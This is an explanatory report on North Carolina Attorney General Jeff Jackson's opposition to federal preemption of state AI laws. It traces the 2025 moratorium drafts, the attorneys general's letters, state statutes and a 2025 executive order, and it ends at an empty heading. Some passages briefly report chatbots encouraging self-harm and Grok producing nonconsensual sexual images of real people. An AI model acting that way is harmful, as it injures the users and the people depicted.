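# Jeff Jackson's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

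## Jeff Jackson, the attorney general's office and the state laws at stake

Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, is the attorney general of North Carolina. He took office in January 2025 after one term in the US House of Representatives, in 2023 and 2024. Since May 2025 he has argued that the federal government should not stop states from making and enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence.

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. President Trump's administration and much of the technology industry favor it for AI, wanting one national policy instead of a "patchwork" of rules that differ from state to state. Jackson and many other state attorneys general, including Republicans, oppose it, arguing that states have been doing the work that Congress has not.

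### What the office can do

Outside North Carolina, people mostly know Jackson for his videos explaining political news in plain terms, which won him a large social media following while he was in Congress. In the Wake Forest Law Review article *North Carolina in Court*, Basden observes that Jackson now posts fewer videos and quotes him calling the attorney general's work "fundamentally a nonpartisan job." Basden finds that hard to reconcile with Jackson's many lawsuits against the Trump administration. The description fits his work on AI better, since Republican attorneys general have signed letters with him. Jackson also draws on his time in the House, where, by his own account, AI bills could not pass.

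As attorney general, Jackson is North Carolina's chief legal officer, and his office's oldest powers are probably its most useful against harms from AI. State law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices in general terms, so he can sue a company that cheats customers with a chatbot. His office is also using antitrust law against the software firm RealPage and several large landlords over rents set with an algorithm. Statutes like these are generally applicable laws, meaning they cover conduct whether or not it involves AI.

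The office plays a smaller part in criminal matters. Elected district attorneys prosecute most crimes in North Carolina, and the attorney general's staff argue for the state when a convicted defendant appeals. Local prosecutors would therefore do most of the enforcing of a law that creates a new AI crime, even when the attorney general defends that law in public.

Jackson can also sign joint letters to Congress, which the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) often circulates among its members. The letters aren't binding, but they show members of Congress how many states' attorneys general object to a bill and which parties they belong to. Because dozens of officials have to agree on the wording, a signature is weaker evidence of Jackson's views than a statement in his own name.

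An attorney general can draft a bill and campaign for it, but the legislature has to pass it. The legislature also controls the office's powers because, as Basden explains, the state constitution specifies none and leaves them to statute. Lawmakers have already barred the office from litigating against the legislature, and a state Senate bill would restrict its suits over presidential orders. Jackson therefore depends on statutes the legislature passes, and a federal law that preempted some of them would leave him with fewer to enforce or defend.

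### What preemption does to a state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when state law conflicts with it. Preemption rests on this clause. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer that result from the structure and purpose of a federal law. Courts may find that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room, as the Supreme Court has found for nuclear safety. They may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law gets in the way of a federal goal.

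Courts can infer preemption only from an existing federal scheme, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The argument since 2025 has therefore been mostly about express preemption clauses, so their exact wording matters a great deal. Congress can add a savings clause to protect named kinds of state law. Courts have also sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. The presumption offers states uncertain protection. According to Adkins and colleagues, the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply to express clauses at all. Lower courts have since disagreed about what that decision means.

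An express clause on AI could take several forms. A moratorium bars states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them. The moratorium proposed in 2025 included no replacement rules. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Ceiling preemption sets a federal standard that overrides stricter state laws. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves more protective state laws in force. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the federal cigarette labeling law as an example of a ceiling and the rules under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as an example of a floor.

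As a hypothetical example, one state could require chatbot companies to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine, while Congress, if it set any standard, could require only a single notice at the start of each conversation.

| Federal measure | The state's hourly reminder | What users in that state must get | What users in a state with no chatbot law must get |
|---|---|---|---|
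| Moratorium with no replacement | Unenforceable until the moratorium ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ceiling | No longer has force | One notice at the start | One notice at the start |
| Floor | Still in force | One notice at the start, then hourly reminders | One notice at the start |

A federal ceiling takes protection away from people in strict states but gives some to people in states that have done nothing. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how strong the federal standard is. A moratorium with no replacement adds no protection in any state, so a good argument against the 2025 moratorium is not necessarily a good argument against a ceiling.

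For an attorney general, it also matters who can enforce the federal rule. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how Congress responded when several states began considering food labeling bills. It wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. Jackson could bring cases under an AI law built on that model, but not if the same law left enforcement to a federal agency alone.

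The same study finds that Congress, in handling earlier technologies from aircraft to genetically modified food, has not typically removed state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Fu and Phillips-Robins also point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private parties. If that is right, the 2025 moratorium, which removed state law without a federal replacement, was open to challenge in court as well as unusual.

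The legal point is not fully settled. The National Constitution Center, an educational institution, says Congress has "at least some authority" to put topics wholly off limits to state law. In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), on sports betting, the Court accepted a 1978 statute that forbids states to regulate airline fares and routes. It read that statute as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of such rules. Defenders of an AI moratorium could argue that it gives AI companies a similar right. The comparison is imperfect because airlines remained under extensive federal safety regulation, while AI developers face nothing equivalent. No court has decided the question because the moratorium never became law.

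### North Carolina's own laws

Jackson cites House Bill 591 of 2024, now Session Law 2024-37, more than any other state law. It applies to offenses committed on or after December 1, 2024. Both chambers passed it unanimously before Jackson took office, and his predecessor Josh Stein, now the governor, said he had helped draft and champion it, according to Legal Newsline's *North Carolina passes bill addressing AI-related sex crimes*. Port City Daily's *AG Jackson cites deepfakes, rental price fixing in opposition to ban* describes it as the first North Carolina law to restrict certain uses of AI.

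The North Carolina General Assembly's legislative summary, *H591* (2024), lists the law's main parts. The law widens the crimes of sexually exploiting a minor to include material modified by technological means. It creates an offense for obscene visual representations of a minor engaging in sexual activity. It clarifies that the state's "revenge porn" statute, which bans disclosing private images, covers altered images. Jackson's office describes these as AI-altered images that attempt to depict an identifiable person. The law also creates the felonies of sexual extortion and aggravated sexual extortion. Port City Daily describes the basic extortion offense as intentionally threatening to disclose a private image that shows explicit nudity.

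The act also covers matters other than AI, including child sex dolls and adults who solicit a child through messages to the child's parents. Threatening to publish a photograph is extortion whether the photograph is real or fake. A federal ban on enforcing "AI laws" would therefore reach some provisions much more clearly than others, and its scope would depend on how Congress defined those laws.

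House Bill 375, filed on March 11, 2025, would go well beyond this. Its sponsors include Ted Davis, the Republican who introduced House Bill 591. According to the UNC School of Government's *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025), the bill would require a clear disclosure on paid political messages that contain a deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party in the 90 days before an election. A candidate depicted in a deepfake could ask a court to stop its publication. Satire, parody and news reporting would be exempt, within limits.

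Beyond elections, the bill would make it a crime to create or possess AI-generated sexual images of children, and would let people sue over fabricated intimate images of themselves. A business using generative AI to talk to someone would have to say so if asked, while members of regulated occupations would have to disclose its use at the outset.

Some of the penalties look like drafting mistakes. A second violation of the election rules within five years would be a Class A felony, the class that covers first-degree murder in North Carolina.

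The bill has so far stalled in the House. Its official text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025), lists four House committees that would have to consider it in turn. In August 2026, the UNC School of Government still listed the referral to the first committee, on March 13, 2025, as the last action. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025.

North Carolina therefore had little AI law to lose. *North Carolina*, a page by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, says that lawmakers there "have yet to prioritize artificial intelligence policies broadly" and lists little beyond House Bill 591. Jackson was defending one criminal statute, but mainly the state's freedom to pass others later. The North Carolina Department of Justice's release announcing his opposition, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes Move to Prohibit States from Enforcing AI* (2025),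 says the moratorium could stop prosecutors from using the 2024 act and would prohibit similar laws in future while adding no new federal protections.

### What other states have passed

Other states had more at stake. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI, according to a New York University count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the remaining laws only set up study bodies or paid for research. Only Colorado passed a broad statute, with duties for developers and users of systems that make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing and employment. In 2025, California and New York added laws on companion chatbots, which have an ongoing relationship with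 a user, and on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Developers of frontier models must adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

Totals for 2025 depend on what one counts. Brennen, who directs the New York University center behind the earlier figure, counts 159 AI laws that year. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* uses another tracker's figure of 136 laws, out of 1,136 bills, and finds that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills, which is much larger than the number of laws. In 2026, David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills.

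By July 1, 2026, states had enacted another 109 AI laws, by Brennen's count. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots or similar products, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. At least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Colorado instead narrowed its broad statute in May, and companies there must now tell people when AI influences an important decision about them (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). Connecticut, Washington and Utah required developers to embed data in digital content so people can see whether AI made or altered it.

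Only a few states have laws on frontier models so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois. Illinois added a requirement for independent audits.

On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, published its own survey of the year. The survey found that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had introduced AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). The association complains that definitions, duties and enforcement standards differ between states, which can raise costs for companies that operate in many of them. Its announcement does not estimate those costs.

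## The proposed ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025

The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Senate Republicans could pass by simple majority. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their text on May 11, 2025 and advanced it early on May 14. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would limit both state AI laws and burdensome new federal ones, whereas the House text restricted only the states.

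### Five versions of the text

Under the version sent to the full U.S. House of Representatives (2025), no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still pass such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell thought they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce (*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*).

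The exceptions covered laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI or sped up permits and procurement for it. They also covered requirements under federal law or under a generally applicable law that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

The drafters joined these exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to satisfy all of them. A general fraud statute would then not qualify, because legislatures don't pass such statutes to promote AI. *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (Brody, 2025) raised this problem about the Senate's version, which kept the same structure.

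Before the floor vote, the House Rules Committee added an exception for any provision that "carries a criminal penalty", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. A House spokesperson said the change would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and preserve criminal penalties for AI abuses, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. The text that the House passed on May 22 also reworded the ban to cover state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. The whole bill passed 215 to 214, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The bill dealt mostly with taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

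The Senate's Byrd rule keeps measures out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet infrastructure. His draft of June 5, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the fund, denied BEAD money to states that broke the moratorium, and dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

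On June 25 Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years, and put the word "or" between the exceptions. He described the pause as a voluntary condition on only the new $500 million. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions* (2025) disputed this because the draft applied the condition to money available under "this section", meaning the statute for the entire fund. The think tank later reported that a June 27 redraft had addressed nearly every such problem, though it still had some concerns.

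Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. Their June 29 version cut the moratorium to five years and named several kinds of law as generally applicable, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety and the use of a person's voice. But it exempted these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably undid the protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation, burdens AI companies almost exclusively, so they could easily call that burden disproportionate.

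| Version | Length | Effect on states | Generally applicable laws | Criminal laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 14 | 10 years | Direct ban | Exempt if they treat AI like comparable systems | No separate exemption |
| House-passed, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban | Same as the committee text | Exempt |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Ban, backed by loss of broadband money | Exempt, with no equal-treatment test | No separate exemption |
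| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | Condition of broadband money | Exempt, and more clearly so | No separate exemption |
| Blackburn-Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Condition of broadband money | Exempt only without "undue or disproportionate burden" | No separate exemption; laws on child sexual abuse material named, subject to the burden test |

### The letter of May 16

While the House was still working on its text, 40 attorneys general, including Jackson, sent Congress a joint letter opposing the moratorium. They came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. The attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led the letter, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). Two of the four, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New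 Hampshire, are Republicans.

The signatories mainly objected that the bill "does not propose any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" state laws, according to StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject 'irresponsible' state AI law moratorium*. They called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms" and expected it to disrupt hundreds of existing and pending measures. Some of these were not chiefly AI laws, such as state privacy statutes that let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. The signatories also expected new problems, "many unforeseeable today".

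The attorneys general did not object to all federal rules. According to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*, they pointed to an earlier bipartisan letter that had recommended a federal framework for high-risk systems, which states would help enforce. That proposal would let a state attorney general enforce a federal standard, but it does not settle whether a state could set a stricter one.

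In his own statement that day, Jackson predicted that "bad actors are going to intentionally misuse" AI "to commit crimes and scam people" and praised the North Carolina legislature for protecting children, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice.

### "Patchwork or nothing"

Jackson made a fuller argument in June, in interviews with Axios and with CNN. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes 10-year AI Enforcement Moratorium on CNN* (2025) reprints the CNN interview. Taken together, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

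1. Congress failed to set safeguards for the internet, privacy and social media.
2. When Jackson was in the House, its majority leadership said it would block all AI bills, and it did.
3. Congress is therefore very unlikely to set safeguards for AI.
4. Over ten years, people will misuse AI in ways nobody can predict today.
5. The real choice is between a patchwork of state safeguards and no safeguards, and ten years with none is unacceptable.

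Republicans conceded much of the point about Congress's record. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Blackburn said in a floor speech on July 1, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and listed failed bills on privacy and AI. Jackson overstated the point when he told CNN that Congress had set no safeguards even for children, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 limits what websites may collect from children under 13.

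Jackson's claim that House leaders had a policy of blocking AI bills is harder to check. He told CNN it was "a matter of stated policy", but he didn't name a leader or say how he learned of the policy in either interview. Blackburn's speech supports the claim that Congress had done little, which is different from a policy of rejecting every AI bill. Jackson served in the House at the time and could well have heard of such a policy, so his account deserves some weight. He also inferred that a blanket refusal showed the issue was "not really about innovation", but this doesn't follow, because leaders who sincerely feared slowing AI down might also refuse every bill.

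The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a counterexample to Jackson's prediction that Congress would do nothing. It makes sharing explicit images without consent a crime, including images made with AI. When CNN's Clare Duffy raised the act, Jackson answered with the history of failed bills and did not discuss it. The House was under the same party's control as during Jackson's own term, so Congress could still pass a narrow AI measure with broad support. But the act addresses only one kind of abuse and does not replace state laws on election deepfakes or discrimination in hiring. Jackson's argument still holds if he claims only that Congress would provide far less protection than the states would lose.

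His argument is also weaker against a ten-year moratorium than against one lasting a year or two. Ten years covers five Congresses, and the policy of one leadership in 2023 and 2024 is poor evidence of what the last of them would do. But a moratorium might itself have made a federal law less likely by removing the pressure that state laws put on Congress. Similar pressure from state bills helped produce national food labeling rules.

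Thierer pointed out that statutes on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI under the moratorium. According to StateScoop, more than 140 civil rights and consumer groups warned that, without transparency rules, regulators might not see enough of a system to enforce such laws. This objection is strong for harm that victims cannot see, such as bias in an automated hiring decision, but weaker for a fake video that is already public.

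### The case for a pause

Supporters mainly objected to the cost of complying with many state laws. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited 1,000 pending state bills, although most state bills never become law. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that following many state regimes "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. Its statement is one of eleven endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, none of which gives a figure for the cost.

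When Axios asked him about small companies, Jackson said, "I'm sympathetic to that argument," but added that a single set of national safeguards was not being proposed. He was right about the House text, which did not include one.

Supporters also warned that state rules would help China overtake the United States. When CNN raised this, Jackson called it "perfectly reasonable" to worry about over-regulating a new technology, but he was more worried about a decade without safeguards. He did not address whether state laws would slow American companies compared with Chinese ones. In the endorsements Cruz's committee collected, supporters asserted that they would but did not measure the effect.

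The pause was also supposed to give Congress time to write a national standard. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said it "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast." Obernolte told the House committee that "Congress needs to get its act together" and that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years. Yet the text set no deadline for a federal law and would not have ended the moratorium early if Congress failed to pass one. Hendrix reports that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a pause but preferred two to four years. A pause of that length would have met much of Jackson's objection.

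Cruz cited the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent and credited it with helping online commerce grow. That law dealt only with taxes, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent, which makes it an awkward comparison for people who promised that the AI pause would be temporary.

### Would House Bill 591 have survived?

Jackson's office warned on May 16 that the moratorium could stop prosecutors from using House Bill 591, North Carolina's 2024 law on sexual images and extortion. This was possible under the committee text, but prosecutors would have had good counterarguments. The law punishes what people do with images, so a court might well have decided that it did not regulate AI systems. Otherwise, the state would have had to argue that the law was generally applicable, which would have been harder because the text joined the exceptions with "and".

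Six days later, the House-passed text exempted the law's criminal provisions from the ban, but not civil remedies. Cantwell noted that the ban would still block laws letting victims sue over AI-generated sexual images.

The Senate left out the criminal exception, which brought the risk back. So when Jackson told CNN in late June that the North Carolina laws at risk were "more in the criminal realm", he was describing the Senate's bill fairly, though not the House's. Brody thought the "or" added on June 25 would save criminal laws that apply across all sectors but not laws aimed specifically at online crimes. House Bill 591 has both kinds of provisions. The Blackburn-Cruz draft named laws on child sexual abuse material but still required them to pass the burden test. Prosecutors could probably have kept using most of House Bill 591 under any version, but only the House-passed text left no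 serious doubt that they could.

Cantwell's staff said the moratorium would block another North Carolina law, a 2003 statute on automatic dialing machines. That seems doubtful, because the bill defined an automated decision system as one derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and a simple dialer need not use any of these.

### The RealPage suit and the landlords' lobbying

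RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. North Carolina joined a national antitrust suit against the company in 2024, alleging that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to push rents up. Jackson announced an amended complaint against six large property managers in January 2025, and one of them, Cortland, settled that April. He mentioned the suit in his May 16 statement but did not say that the moratorium would end it. His press secretary told Port City Daily that the office was still reviewing the moratorium's effect.

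Rent-setting software closely fits the bill's definition of an automated decision system because it analyzes data and recommends a price to a human manager. A law aimed at it would therefore have been at risk of preemption. Cantwell lists ordinances in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis that ban rent-setting algorithms.

The antitrust suit was much safer. The House-passed text covered only the laws "of that State", so it did not affect federal antitrust claims. State antitrust law is generally applicable, since it forbids rent fixing with or without an algorithm. The law firm Kelley Drye saw no intention to affect such neutral laws, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said the same of the June 25 text. RealPage could still have relied on the "and" in the early versions, or argued that the burden on its software was "undue"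 under the last one. The state claims would probably have survived after more litigation.

The National Multifamily Housing Council, a trade group that represents RealPage and property managers in the suit, disclosed lobbying for the moratorium in the first quarter of 2025, according to Port City Daily. The committee did not publish its text until May, so the group may have been lobbying on an earlier proposal, or the newspaper may have described the disclosure loosely. The National Apartment Association, whose members include RealPage, disclosed lobbying on AI and housing more generally. RealPage disclosed spending $70,000 on advice about "algorithmic housing issues". These filings show an interest in the subject, but not that landlords shaped the text or that it would have protected them in court.

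The suit continued after the moratorium failed. Rico (2025) reported a deal that November in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*.

### Who turned the Senate

Jackson's office later said that attorneys general had "successfully defeated" the proposal. They contributed, but contemporary accounts give most of the credit to others.

Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Cruz within a day, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025). If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, only four Republicans needed to join them. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits advocacy groups with warning that states could lose their broadband money and that the compromise would not protect Tennessee's laws for children and artists. The Associated Press, in Broadband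 Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), emphasizes a campaign by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and activists. One of the activists, Mike Davis, went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty".

Attorneys general were part of this coalition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists 40 of them and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. On June 18 Cantwell and Blackburn held a public discussion with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Skrmetti, the Tennessee attorney general, is a Republican from Blackburn's state and was probably better placed than Jackson to influence her. Axios reported that Jackson was also talking to members of both parties, but none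 of these accounts credits him with changing a vote.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The Dallas Express reported that Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the provision. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, and supporters tried again that autumn with a defense bill.

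## The defense bill and the executive order, November 2025 to January 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach measures to it that would be hard to pass alone. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the NDAA, so supporters of preemption could have proposed a ban on state AI laws without tying it to broadband money. But the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support.

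House Republicans were reportedly considering such a ban in November 2025, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). On November 18, Trump posted that "overregulation by the States" threatened economic growth and called for "one Federal Standard." Reuters's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (Godoy, 2025) reported that he also asked Congress to put a provision blocking state AI laws in the defense bill.

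Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as wanting national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. This is weak evidence that all four backed the NDAA provision, because a company can want national standards without wanting a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place.

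Jackson and 35 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25 to oppose the preemption provision, and more than 270 state lawmakers also opposed it. Representative Matsui, a California Democrat, and other House members sent their own letter on November 26 (Matsui, 2025). Congress left the provision out of the final law, according to the National Law Review. The attorneys general may have helped, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July, so the provision would have had a hard time there anyway.

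### The letter of November 25

Jackson led the November letter with Republicans Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire and Democrat Letitia James of New York. He had been one of 40 signatories to the May letter, so the November letter is better evidence of his own views.

The attorneys general asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill. In passages that JURIST quotes, they warned of scams, of "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger users' mental health, and of AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways." The release from Jackson's office, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban on State* (2025), gives more detail, mentioning "grandparent scams," in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, and chatbots that encourage children and adults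 to harm themselves.

Some of these harms are already illegal under older laws. A grandparent scam, for example, is fraud whether or not the caller has cloned a voice. According to Terrell (2025), *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, the signatories argued that states also need "narrowly tailored" new laws to "complement longstanding" consumer protection statutes. The case for new laws is stronger for chatbots, since a company whose product has sexual conversations with a child may not have deceived anyone. The National Association of Attorneys General lists other steps states had already taken, including rules on algorithmic rent-setting, spam calls and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

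The signatories ended by offering to work with Congress on "a substantive effort." That effort could produce either minimum standards that states could exceed or a limit on how far states could go, and the signatories did not all want the same thing. James said that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations." Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a Democrat who had helped lead the May letter, did not sign this one. In his separate letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he also opposed the moratorium but said the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. He acknowledged that a patchwork imposes "unnecessary and burdensome costs" and gave Colorado's AI law as an example.

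The number of states signing fell from 37 in May to 32 in November. The District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands signed both letters, and the Northern Mariana Islands joined in November. Trump's support for the ban may have made some Republicans reluctant to sign, but conservative states such as Idaho, Louisiana and Mississippi still did. Colorado's absence had a different explanation.

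### The AI Task Force

Jackson and Brown had already begun working together. On November 13 they announced an AI Task Force of attorneys general, in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft and with help from the Attorney General Alliance, an association of state attorneys general. It has three jobs, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025):

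1. Identify new problems with AI, with help from law enforcement and outside experts.
2. Develop "basic safeguards" that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children.
3. Give attorneys general a standing forum in which to follow the technology and coordinate their responses.

The safeguards would be voluntary, because a task force can't make law. But a company that promises to follow them and doesn't may have deceived its customers, and an attorney general can sue over that. If dozens of attorneys general agreed on one set of expectations, companies would also get some of the uniformity they want without federal preemption. That may be part of the appeal for OpenAI, which was also calling for national standards. The obvious risk is that companies will help write safeguards that require little of them.

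The task force first met in mid-January 2026, when Jackson told dozens of attorneys general, "We are stronger when we speak with one voice." It has produced few visible results so far. The Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page lists the same three jobs and the two chairs, but no safeguards. *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood, 2026) still described Jackson as a co-leader in September 2026.

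Jackson has made more progress by confronting companies directly. On January 23 he led 35 attorneys general in demanding that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stop its chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating and* (2026). By then xAI had taken some measures that appeared to reduce the number of images. Kentucky, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wyoming joined this demand but had not signed the November letter, so some attorneys general evidently find it easier to oppose an abuse than to oppose preemption.

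### What Trump ordered

A draft executive order against state AI laws circulated while Congress considered the defense bill. Sources told Reuters on November 21 that the effort was on hold, but Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

In the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argues that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be free to innovate. He objects that state laws create "50 different regulatory regimes," which are hardest on startups, that they increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and that they sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

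The complaint about compliance costs is reasonable, and Weiser had made much the same one. But "50 different regulatory regimes" is an exaggeration, given how narrow most state AI laws were. On bias, Trump's example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which he says "may even force" models to produce false results to avoid a different impact on protected groups. This could happen if a developer altered an accurate prediction to equalize outcomes. But an employer could also respond without falsifying anything, by no longer relying on that prediction.

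The order gives federal officials seven main tasks:

| Task | Who does it | Deadline | Direct effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws | US attorney general | 30 days | None unless a court rules against the law |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | 90 days | None, but a listed law may attract a suit or cost the state money |
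| Deny some broadband (BEAD) money to states with listed laws | Commerce Department | 90 days | None, since the state can keep its law and lose the money |
| Consider similar conditions on discretionary grants | All agencies | None given | A state may have to promise not to enforce its law during the grant |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | To begin within 90 days of the Commerce list | Could preempt conflicting laws if the FCC has the authority |
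| Explain when the ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 90 days | None unless courts accept the FTC's reasoning |
| Recommend a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | White House advisers | None given | None unless Congress passes it |

The Commerce Department's list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Beyond that, Trump does not define "onerous," so a state can't tell from the order alone whether its law is at risk. The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment funds," the money left over after paying to build networks, so it is narrower than Cruz's June proposals, at least as their critics read them.

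Trump told his advisers not to recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They may exempt other topics too. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

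North Carolina's House Bill 591 seems to be at little risk either way, because it does not require developers to make their models produce particular outputs or disclosures.

### Why an order can't repeal a state law

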